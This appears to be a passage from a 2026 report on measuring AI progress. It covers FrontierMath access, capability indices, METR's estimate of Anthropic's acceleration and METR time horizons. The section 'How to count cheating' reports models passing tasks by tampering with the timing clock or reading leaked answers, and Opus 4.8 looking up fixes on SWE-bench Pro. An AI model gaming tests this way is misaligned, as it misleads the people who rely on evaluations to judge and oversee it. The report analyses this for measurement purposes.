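One way benchmark designers answer these objections is to keep the items private. But Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI, which commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath problems, has access to all but 50 of the solutions. OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions.

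If this access had helped its models much, they should have done better on those 28. They did worse:

| Model | 28 problems OpenAI could see | 20 problems held out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 25% | 55% |

Epoch AI says the difference between GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the held-out problems and the others isn't statistically significant. The held-out problems may be easier, though, which could hide a modest advantage on the others. Testing another company's model on both sets would help settle this, because it would face the same difference in difficulty without having had access to the problems. Still, the scores are fairly good evidence against large-scale memorisation. But keeping FrontierMath private may have helped its errors go uncorrected for over a year.

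New test items, such as the recent ExploitBench vulnerabilities, rule out memorised answers if they postdate the training data. But they don't stay new for long, and each new set may differ in difficulty from the last, which makes progress harder to track. Developers can also still train models for the general type of question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, recommends benchmarks that add new questions every month or generate them during the test. Generating questions during the test works well for counting problems, where a program can also calculate the correct answers, but less well for medicine.

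Solved open problems are the strongest evidence against memorisation, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had found. If a program has checked the proof, there is also no answer key that could contain errors. In August 2026, OpenAI published results on ten major problems, all from an internal version of Astra. The tokens used to find them would have cost about $2,000 in total at Sol's prices, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* in the newsletter thezvi.

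Ten successes don't give a success rate, though. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems and failed, but didn't say how many. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom cite, raises this issue and several others. Announcements often leave out the cost and how much mathematicians helped. It can also be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature, as the 2011 preprint illustrates, because a problem can be officially open even when most of the work has been published.

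The October release was better in this respect. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and produced 722 manuscripts, of which OpenAI withdrew three. That suggests a success rate of at most 18%. The manuscripts form 372 groups, so the rate is lower if several of them concern the same problem.

A solved problem doesn't necessarily show that a new model is better than the old ones, either. After an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős in May 2026, a mathematician got the publicly available GPT-5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* argues that OpenAI should have tested earlier models first. This is a fair objection to treating the result as a sign of rapid progress, but it doesn't make the result less impressive. If anything, the reproduction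 means that an AI had this ability earlier than people realised.

Open problems are also much more useful as tests in mathematics than in most other fields. A computer can check a new proof in Lean within hours or days, but someone has to try a model's new treatment plan on patients to find out whether it is better than a doctor's.

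## Combining many benchmarks into one capability scale

A single benchmark can be misleading, and it eventually saturates. Combining many benchmarks might help with both problems. It also seems natural, since a model that does well in mathematics usually does well in coding and science too. Several researchers have therefore tried to summarize each model with one or a few numbers.

### Finding a common factor in a table of scores

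How much a single number can capture is something one can calculate. Here are invented scores for five models on three benchmarks:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Images | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30 | 27 | 33 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 46 | 34 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 54 | 66 | 60 |
| E | 70 | 73 | 67 | 70 |

The average score on each benchmark is 50, and the squared differences between the scores and 50 add up to 3,180. If we instead guess that each model scored its own average, shown in the last column, on all three benchmarks, the squared errors add up to 180. One number per model therefore accounts for 94% of the variation.

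The remaining errors have a pattern. B and E are better at coding than at images, while A and D are better at images. A second number, for how much better a model is at coding than at images, accounts for the other 6%.

Principal component analysis finds such numbers automatically. It picks the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variation (in this table, the plain average), then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. Factor analysis is similar, but it treats part of the variation as specific to each test and looks for factors that explain the rest. It is the method behind the psychological theory that Hendrycks and colleagues used for their definition of AGI.

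*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies that applied principal component analysis to real benchmark scores. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a few components explain much of the variation among language models. In 2025, Greg Burnham found that two components explain most of the variation in Epoch AI's benchmark data. The first roughly matches general capability. He called the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern common among Anthropic's Claude models.

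The common factor's share of the variation, such as the 94% above, depends heavily on which models are in the table. If the five averages were 46, 48, 50, 52 and 54, and each model leaned towards coding or images by as many points as before, the common factor would account for only 40% of the variation and the leaning for 60%. A dominant common factor may therefore result mainly from comparing very weak models with very strong ones.

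### Whether the factor is general intelligence

Psychologists also find a common factor in people's test scores, and many call it general intelligence, or g. A common factor in language models' benchmark scores does not necessarily mean that they have a g of their own.

The best evidence for taking the combined capability number seriously is that it predicts results on tests that were not used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues compared it with models' time horizons, the length of task they can complete, which are measured on a separate set of tests. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The capability number accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Some of this agreement is expected because newer models do better on both measures,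 but the combined number still did better than most single benchmarks.

A number can predict well without measuring a single underlying ability, though. If children aged 5 to 15 took tests of reading, arithmetic and sprinting, their scores would share a large common factor that mostly reflected age. Scale may have a similar effect on language models, making larger ones better at most things. Ruan and colleagues found that within some families of models, the components rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute. A fairer comparison with human g would use models trained with similar amounts of compute, much as psychologists compare people of the same age.

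Shared training data could also produce a common factor. Developers train on much the same web pages, books and code, and when a developer improves its whole collection, many scores rise together, even if the abilities they measure are unrelated inside the model.

A combined scale also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Twenty benchmarks of this kind aren't twenty independent pieces of evidence, and averaging them won't remove a bias they share.

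A more serious problem for questions about AGI is that the factors don't reflect any ability that all the models lack. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so the test has no effect on any of the factors. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories, which almost any adult can do. The common factor could account for all the variation between models even if every one of them lacked such an ability.

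### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Averaging scores works only if every model has been tested on every benchmark, which is rare. Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They developed a method that works despite these gaps, and Epoch AI uses it for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index.

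The method assumes that three numbers determine a score:

predicted score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model with C equal to D should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A benchmark whose items are all about equally hard has a steep slope.

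This is a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. The score stays near 0% while the benchmark is much too hard for a model, then rises and flattens out near 100%.

For example, WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about sentences, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The first version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so its predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−1.60)), or 83%. GPT-5, at 2.65, should score 93%. On an imaginary harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, the two models should score 3% and 65%. The same 1.05 gain in capability raises the predicted score by 10 points on one test and 62 on the other, so a sudden jump on one benchmark is poor evidence of a sudden jump in ability.

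A computer finds the values of C, D and α that bring the predictions as close as possible to the known scores. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 88% on the first and 50% on the second. The second benchmark must then be 2 units harder. Another model that scored 73% on the second should score 95% on the first, even if nobody has tested it there. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because it would provide too few links.

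The predictions are good on average, but the errors show a pattern. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Burnham's second component describes these relative strengths, which a single capability score leaves out.

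The index also has technical weaknesses. It uses each benchmark's average score rather than the results on individual questions, so splitting a benchmark into two halves would roughly double its weight. A new benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate while all models score near zero on it, and Ho and colleagues think they have somewhat overestimated it for the newest tests. And because benchmarks saturate, the index needs a steady supply of harder ones.

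### Progress on the index

Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by 0.55 units per year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. When they allowed the trend to change once, the best fit put the change in April 2024. The rate was 0.352 units per year before then and 0.689 after, 1.95 times as fast. This was just below the factor of 2 they had set as the threshold for an acceleration.

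To test how reliable such a result is, they ran the same procedure on artificial data. It usually detected a real doubling within two or three months, but when the data contained no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the procedure as an alarm that prompts further investigation.

Later evidence supports an acceleration around that time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. Three of four capability metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models.

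The published index uses larger numbers than the paper. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores all other models relative to them. GPT-4 is at about 126 on this scale. In September 2026 Epoch AI put Astra at 167, a gain of 17 points over GPT-5 in 13 months, or about 16 points per year. That is close to Epoch AI's trend of about 14 points per year since September 2024, so the public index doesn't show a clear second acceleration up to Astra.

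### Anthropic's index and METR's report

The trend may look different when unreleased models are included. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic's own version of the index, AECI, includes unreleased models. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

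METR is more cautious overall than this interval suggests. It believes Anthropic is improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate depends on the unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Without the newest models, Anthropic's estimate in the Haiku 5.5 documentation had been 1.7. As thezvi concedes, someone looking only at public models can still argue that there was one step up, with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, and otherwise no change of pace.

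The estimated speed-up also depends on where the "after" period begins. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, gives a speed-up of 1.86 if it begins with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 if it begins one model later, with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was announced only two months after Opus 4.6, so a single strong model determines most of the higher figure. Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend of about 13.6 points per year, or about five months ahead of it. METR's comparison covers a full year and more models, so it is less sensitive to any one of them.

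METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with a lot of uncertainty. Researchers use the models mostly as assistants. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR considers very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and faster work by individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

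The figure of 1.9 has other possible explanations. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The index also measures tasks whose results are easy to check, where reinforcement learning works best, so models may have improved less on vaguer work. And Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its normal pace had been 30% higher than measured, the speed-up would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9. METR notes that it may also have underestimated the acceleration, since further automation of research could raise the pace again.

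Outsiders can't settle this, because before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the details are "commercially sensitive" and that publishing them "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. But METR was free to say how it judged the risk, and it also published a review of Anthropic's August risk report that criticized the company. KSL quotes the review's conclusion that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The finding of an acceleration is therefore credible, but outsiders can't reproduce the 1.9 because it was measured on a private scale.

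### An order and a rate, but no distance

Suppose that the index and METR's estimate are both exactly right. They would still leave open how far any model is from general intelligence.

The first reason is that the scale's zero and unit are conventions. Ho and colleagues point out that adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged. So does doubling them all and halving the slopes. They therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, and they used WinoGrande to set both. GPT-5's score of 150 is about 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but this doesn't make GPT-5 15% more capable, just as 23 °C is not 15% hotter than 20 °C.

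Comparisons between differences survive these changes. If a model gained twice as many points this year as last year, it did so whatever the zero and the unit, which is why METR can report a ratio of rates. But even this assumes that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of progress, and the data don't establish that. Replace each capability C with X = e^C and each difficulty D with Y = e^D. The formula then becomes

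predicted score = X^α/(X^α + Y^α)

which gives exactly the same predictions for every model and benchmark. On the old scale, the best models rise by a steady 0.55 per year. On the new one, they grow by 73% per year and get further ahead each time. Whether progress looks steady or explosive therefore depends partly on which of two equally accurate scales someone draws.

The second reason is that no point on the scale is marked "general intelligence". A naive extrapolation by Ho and colleagues puts the best models at about 4.4 by October 2028, roughly two more jumps the size of the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5. They also say it is unclear what a capability of 3 would mean.

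Giving the same benchmarks to people wouldn't establish where human level falls on the scale. A typical adult can solve many of the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which language models did poorly on for years, but would probably get nothing right on FrontierMath, and one number can't describe both results. Mathematicians would fall at a different point on the scale, so someone would have to decide which group to use as the reference.

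Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said, "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there", which R&D World took as a description of how close AGI is. To see what such a percentage would require, suppose that everyone agreed to place AGI at a capability of 3, or alternatively at 4. Both values are arbitrary. GPT-5, at 2.65, would then have covered this much of the distance:

| Start of the journey | AGI at 3, original scale | AGI at 3, exponential scale | AGI at 4, original scale | AGI at 4, exponential scale |
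| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WinoGrande's difficulty | 88% | 69% | 66% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 61% | 44% | 19% |

Every cell uses the same model and benchmark scores. "70% of the way to AGI" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a start, an end and a scale, and the benchmarks don't determine any of these. The percentage from Hendrycks and colleagues' definition has an endpoint only because they chose one and gave each ability a weight.

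Brockman may have been describing how convinced he was that current models deserve the name, rather than a distance. In the same interview he said that new models had gone from doing "like 20% of your tasks to like 80%". Tasks can at least be listed and counted, although he gave no list, and the figure doesn't show how hard the remaining fifth is. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom R&D World quotes in reply, rejects the idea of a single scale because in his view "the mind is not one thing" but has parts that work in different ways. The index isn't evidence against this view, since it assumes a single number from the start. That number does predict a great deal about today's benchmark scores, which makes it useful for comparing models with each other but much less useful for comparing them with a mind.

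## Measuring progress by the length of tasks

METR, the nonprofit that examined Anthropic's internal data, measures the length of a task by the hours a skilled person needs for it. Hours are a familiar unit, whereas an index score of 167 doesn't correspond to anything outside the index. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), AXRP's interview with a METR researcher, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

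The length of a task is the time it takes a person, not how long the model can work on its own. A model might need only ten minutes for a task that takes a person hours.

### From people's times to a horizon

METR needs tasks that range from trivial to very hard. The original study, from March 2025, combined three sets of tasks, which *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes. One has 66 single steps from a software developer's work, each taking a person between 1 and 30 seconds. RE-Bench, at the other end, has AI research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Most tasks between a minute and 16 hours come from the third set, HCAST, which includes cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning work.

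METR pays people with the right expertise to do the tasks and records how long they take. If two people finish a task in 2 hours and 8 hours, METR uses the geometric mean, 4 hours, as the task's length. The mean leaves out people who give up, so a task that the slower half of people don't finish will look shorter than it should.

The model then attempts each task several times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to the success rates, the same stretched S that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR gets a task's difficulty from people's times:

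success rate = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂H − log₂t)))

- t is the length of the task.
- H is the model's 50% horizon. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the success rate is 50%.
- β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls each time the length doubles.

Because of the logarithms, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. For a model with a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6, the curve gives these success rates:

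| Task length | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 2 hours | 77% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. For this model, that requires β(log₂H − log₂t) to equal ln(0.8/0.2), which is 1.386. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 8 hours divided by 2^2.31, or about 1.6 hours. The same calculation gives 38 minutes for 90% and 16 minutes for 95%. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be 3.1 hours, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in how reliable they are on shorter tasks.

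The logistic shape of the curve is an assumption. If the model instead had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, and still succeeded on half of 8-hour tasks, its 80% horizon would be 2.6 hours, not very far from the logistic curve's 1.6. But it would succeed on 0.4% of 64-hour tasks, while the logistic curve gives 14%. Both curves might fit tasks of up to 16 hours tolerably well, so a horizon estimate is much less meaningful when it is longer than the tasks METR has tested.

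### The trend since 2019

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that how long a task takes people strongly predicts whether a model will complete it. Models from early 2025 almost always completed tasks that take people less than four minutes, but completed fewer than 10% of those that take more than about four hours. The 50% horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

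Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded values for some well-known models:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months. That is 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.7 months.

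In January 2026 METR released a second version of its test, with more long tasks and without some flawed ones. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and the new values mostly fell within the old intervals. Opus 4.5, for example, went from 4 hours and 50 minutes to 5 hours and 20 minutes. But the doubling time depends heavily on where the trend line starts:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
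| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on this release, puts current growth at about tenfold per year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth per year means a doubling every 3.6 months. Starting the trend line at a later date reveals a change of pace sooner, but it leaves fewer models, so each one has more influence on the line.

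### How uncertain the longest readings are

The 12-hour time horizon estimated for Opus 4.6 has a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes Rein as writing of such results, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Assuming GPT-5's three hours is exact, a true horizon of 5 hours for Opus 4.6 would mean a doubling time of about eight months, while 66 hours would mean about six weeks. The Opus 4.6 estimate alone is therefore too uncertain to show whether progress sped up that winter.

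The interval is so wide because most of METR's tasks are now too easy to tell a horizon of 5 hours from one of 66. With a slope of 0.6, the curve predicts:

| 50% horizon | Success on 32-minute tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 hours | 87% | 27% |
| 12 hours | 94% | 44% |
| 66 hours | 98% | 77% |

A few faulty tasks could hide the differences in the middle column. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks under four minutes and 94% of tasks between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours. More tasks of these lengths would barely narrow the interval. The paper argues that METR needs tasks that take 16 hours to five days.

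METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the same problem, calling the January version of the tasks "now nearly saturated". Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In May, METR could only say that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

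Timing experts on longer tasks is expensive. Paying five experts $100 an hour for a 40-hour task costs $20,000, and a hundred such tasks would cost $2 million. METR can probably afford this, since its *Updates* lists about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. Finding enough experts who will spend a week on an artificial task may be harder.

Even among tasks that take a few hours, *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 in a range that mattered a great deal for earlier models. If a model solves half of 14 tasks, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. With a slope of 0.6, an error of that size would change the horizon by a factor of almost 1.9 in either direction, if no other data constrained the estimate. METR has also published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, and many of those in this range are cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning problems,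 so a developer could easily train for them.

Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview didn't break METR's chart, because the tasks are too short only for measuring horizons at 50% success and still leave plenty of room at 80% or 95%. The worked example supports him at 80%, where a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of only about 3.2 hours, well within the range of the tests. His argument is weaker at 95%, because if 5% of the tasks are faulty, even a perfect model might score no higher than that.

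### How to count cheating

A model can pass a task by cheating. If asked to make a program faster, it might change the clock that measures the speed, or find the expected output in a file that the testers forgot to remove. Testers who notice this have to decide how to count the attempt. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's time horizon depended on how METR counted cheating, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

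Here is how large the effect can be, with invented numbers. A model attempts 40 tasks that each take people 16 hours. It solves 16 honestly, fails 12, and passes the other 12 by cheating. With a slope of 0.6, and with only these tasks to go by, the horizon could be any of these:

| Treatment of the 12 attempts | Success rate | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 40% | 10 hours |
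| Leave them out | 57% | 22 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | 43 hours |

Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures assumes it couldn't have done the work, which may also be wrong. Opus 4.8 could evidently have solved about three quarters of the SWE-bench Pro tasks where it looked up the fix. If the same proportion held here, the model could have solved 9 of the 12 honestly, and its horizon would be 29 hours.

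Leaving out attempts in which a model cheated biases the result if models cheat mainly on tasks they find hard. The remaining tasks are then easier than the full set, so the estimated time horizon is too long. The only good solution is to close the loophole and run those tasks again, but this takes time, and the model may find another loophole.

Cheating matters most for the longest tasks. There are few of them, so cheating on a handful of attempts can change the result. They also tend to give a model more files to search and more chances to interfere with the scoring, and a person has to read a much longer record to notice the cheating.

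### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, appeared on 20 November. It covers publicly available models and focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities are still improving exponentially on tasks that a program can check, but models remain weaker on tasks that need judgment.

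Estimated task lengths are less reliable than measured ones. If METR overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, all horizons would double but their growth rate would stay the same. But if it overestimated only the longest tasks, the newest models' horizons would be inflated the most, since only those models solve many of these tasks, and progress would look faster than it was.

In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design a new evaluation of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models have still improved at this kind of task. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than actual usefulness, since some models cleared it without producing a useful design.

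Designing an evaluation is a good test of judgment because a design can look competent and still be worthless. A model might propose 200 well-written programming problems with a working scoring script. A researcher would reject them if every current model already solved all 200, or if a published test already measured the same thing. It would be hard to write a script that catches these flaws or a training reward for avoiding them.

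In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used similar material in September, when it evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release on five tasks (METR, 2026). One was LMCA, a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. Another was a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anyone can verify a speedrun result with a clock, while the only standard for the arguments is what careful people think of them.

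This makes a score on such arguments harder to interpret. A model that disagrees with the raters could have bad judgment or could have noticed a flaw they missed. People disagree about philosophical arguments too, so a fair human baseline would be how well one qualified person's ratings match those of the others. But people did better than the models, so the task evidently measures something that qualified people share and the models partly lack.

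Ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" rank performance but don't show how fast it is improving, so they can't be used to draw a trend line. It is also unclear how many hours of human work a good judgment takes, since someone with twenty years in the field might see the flaw in an argument in ten seconds. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

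The weaker results on judgment fit what Epoch AI found in other data. The three metrics that showed an acceleration mainly covered programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration and hasn't been a focus of recent reinforcement learning. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect.

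### From a working week to a working year

The most tempting use of a time horizon is to extend the line. Suppose that a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a working week. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times as long:

log₂(2,000/40) = log₂(50) ≈ 5.6 doublings

At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes about 20 months. At the older pace of seven months, it takes about 40.

An error in the starting point affects the forecast less than an error in the doubling time, which is multiplied by all 5.6 doublings. If the true horizon is 20 hours instead of 40, the forecast moves by one doubling, or 3.6 months. If the error were as large as the upper end of Opus 4.6's interval allows, 66 hours instead of 12, the forecast would move by about nine months.

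The forecast also depends on the success rate required. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings behind the 50% horizon. A model that completes 80% of year-long tasks would arrive about eight months after one that completes half of them, or 16 months at the slower pace. For 95% success, the delays are 18 and 34 months. These estimates assume that the slope stays the same.

The doubling time has already changed once and could change again. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the compute that developers spend. When reinforcement learning is 1% of the total, a developer can increase it tenfold with little effect on the overall budget. Once it is half, doubling it would use up the whole budget, and after that it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

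Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worries that AI systems could speed up the research that produces their successors, which would then speed it up further. A naive extrapolation of this feedback implies superintelligence within a year. METR's finding on Anthropic's rate of progress, discussed in the previous section, prompted her post, though she didn't work on METR's report.

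Small changes in the doubling time add up. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, a horizon of one working year is about 26 months away instead of 20. If each takes 10% less time, it is about 16 months away, but that pattern would have to break at some point because it would make the horizon infinite after 36 months. The newest measurements are still too uncertain to distinguish these possibilities.

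Defining a 2,000-hour task is a harder problem. The parts of such a task depend on each other. In building a new operating system, for example, a bad decision in the second week can ruin something in the eighth month. Fixing 2,000 unrelated bugs that take an hour each is also a year's work, but METR would count this as 2,000 one-hour tasks. Most projects of that size involve several people, and their goals change along the way. To use one as a test, METR would have to specify it completely in advance, find someone to do it alone, and write a program to check whether it succeeded. Until someone tests models on such tasks, any claim of a one-year horizon is an extrapolation from a curve fitted to much shorter ones.

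The forecast therefore depends on a reliable starting value, a steady doubling time, a slope that doesn't change, and long tasks that are difficult in the same way as short ones. I find the last assumption the least convincing. Short programming tasks mostly test whether the model can find and carry out a solution, while a year-long project also tests whether it can recognize a bad plan early. METR found the models weakest at a similar kind of judgment.

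### Why a long horizon isn't breadth

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a system can complete in one kind of work, so it is weak evidence of how many kinds of work the system can do. In the nineteenth century, William Shanks spent years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand, and got the later ones wrong. A laptop calculates them correctly in less than a second. Ordinary computers have therefore had a time horizon of many years on such calculations for decades, but nobody would call them generally intelligent.

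METR's tasks are much more varied than this, but they are still mostly software and AI research. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) stresses that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI systems can take over. Marcus points out that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do most things a person can do in 16 hours, such as watching a new two-hour film and discussing the plot sensibly. METR noted in a 2025 post that models with rapidly growing horizons still couldn't reliably handle the work of a remote executive assistant.

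METR lists several systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. Programs score all of METR's tasks, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None requires dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few heavily penalize a single mistake. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin uses these differences to argue that the chart provides almost no evidence about the automation of knowledge work. He adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks.

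"Almost nothing" goes too far. The same paper found that models improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, which suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without necessarily changing the trend. A biased sample of people would also affect the results for old and new models alike, unless the bias was worse for long tasks. Timing errors would have to be implausibly large to account for the growth from minutes to hours, which is real progress at programming. Witkin's objections are much stronger against treating the hours as a measure of how much work of any kind models can do. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its own research tasks lasting two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, considers this far below what METR's chart implies.

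A long horizon can even hide a missing ability. The imaginary office assistant from earlier in this report forgets everything overnight, but if it works 20 times as fast as a person, it finishes a 40-hour task in two hours, before it forgets anything. It could have a horizon of a working week, or even of 160 hours, without being able to remember its employer's instructions from one day to the next.

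## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under this definition, benchmark scores matter only as far as they predict how well a system does jobs. Lee notes that benchmark tasks are usually well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

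Suppose that in a benchmark, the imaginary office assistant has to use two files to list every payment without a matching invoice, and a script checks its list. In an office, someone might raise the same problem by asking, "March looks off, can you find out why?" To answer, the assistant needs to know that a supplier changed its invoice numbers in February, but nobody wrote this down and only two people remember it. The assistant may not learn whether its explanation was right until the auditors come in the autumn, if it learns at all.

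### Tests built from paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes a person about seven hours. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the model's result with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

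In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. A second professional who did the same tasks equally well would win half of the comparisons that weren't ties, so a score of 50% or somewhat more means that the model is about as good as the professionals on these tasks. The percentages do not measure the share of a professional's work that a model can take over.

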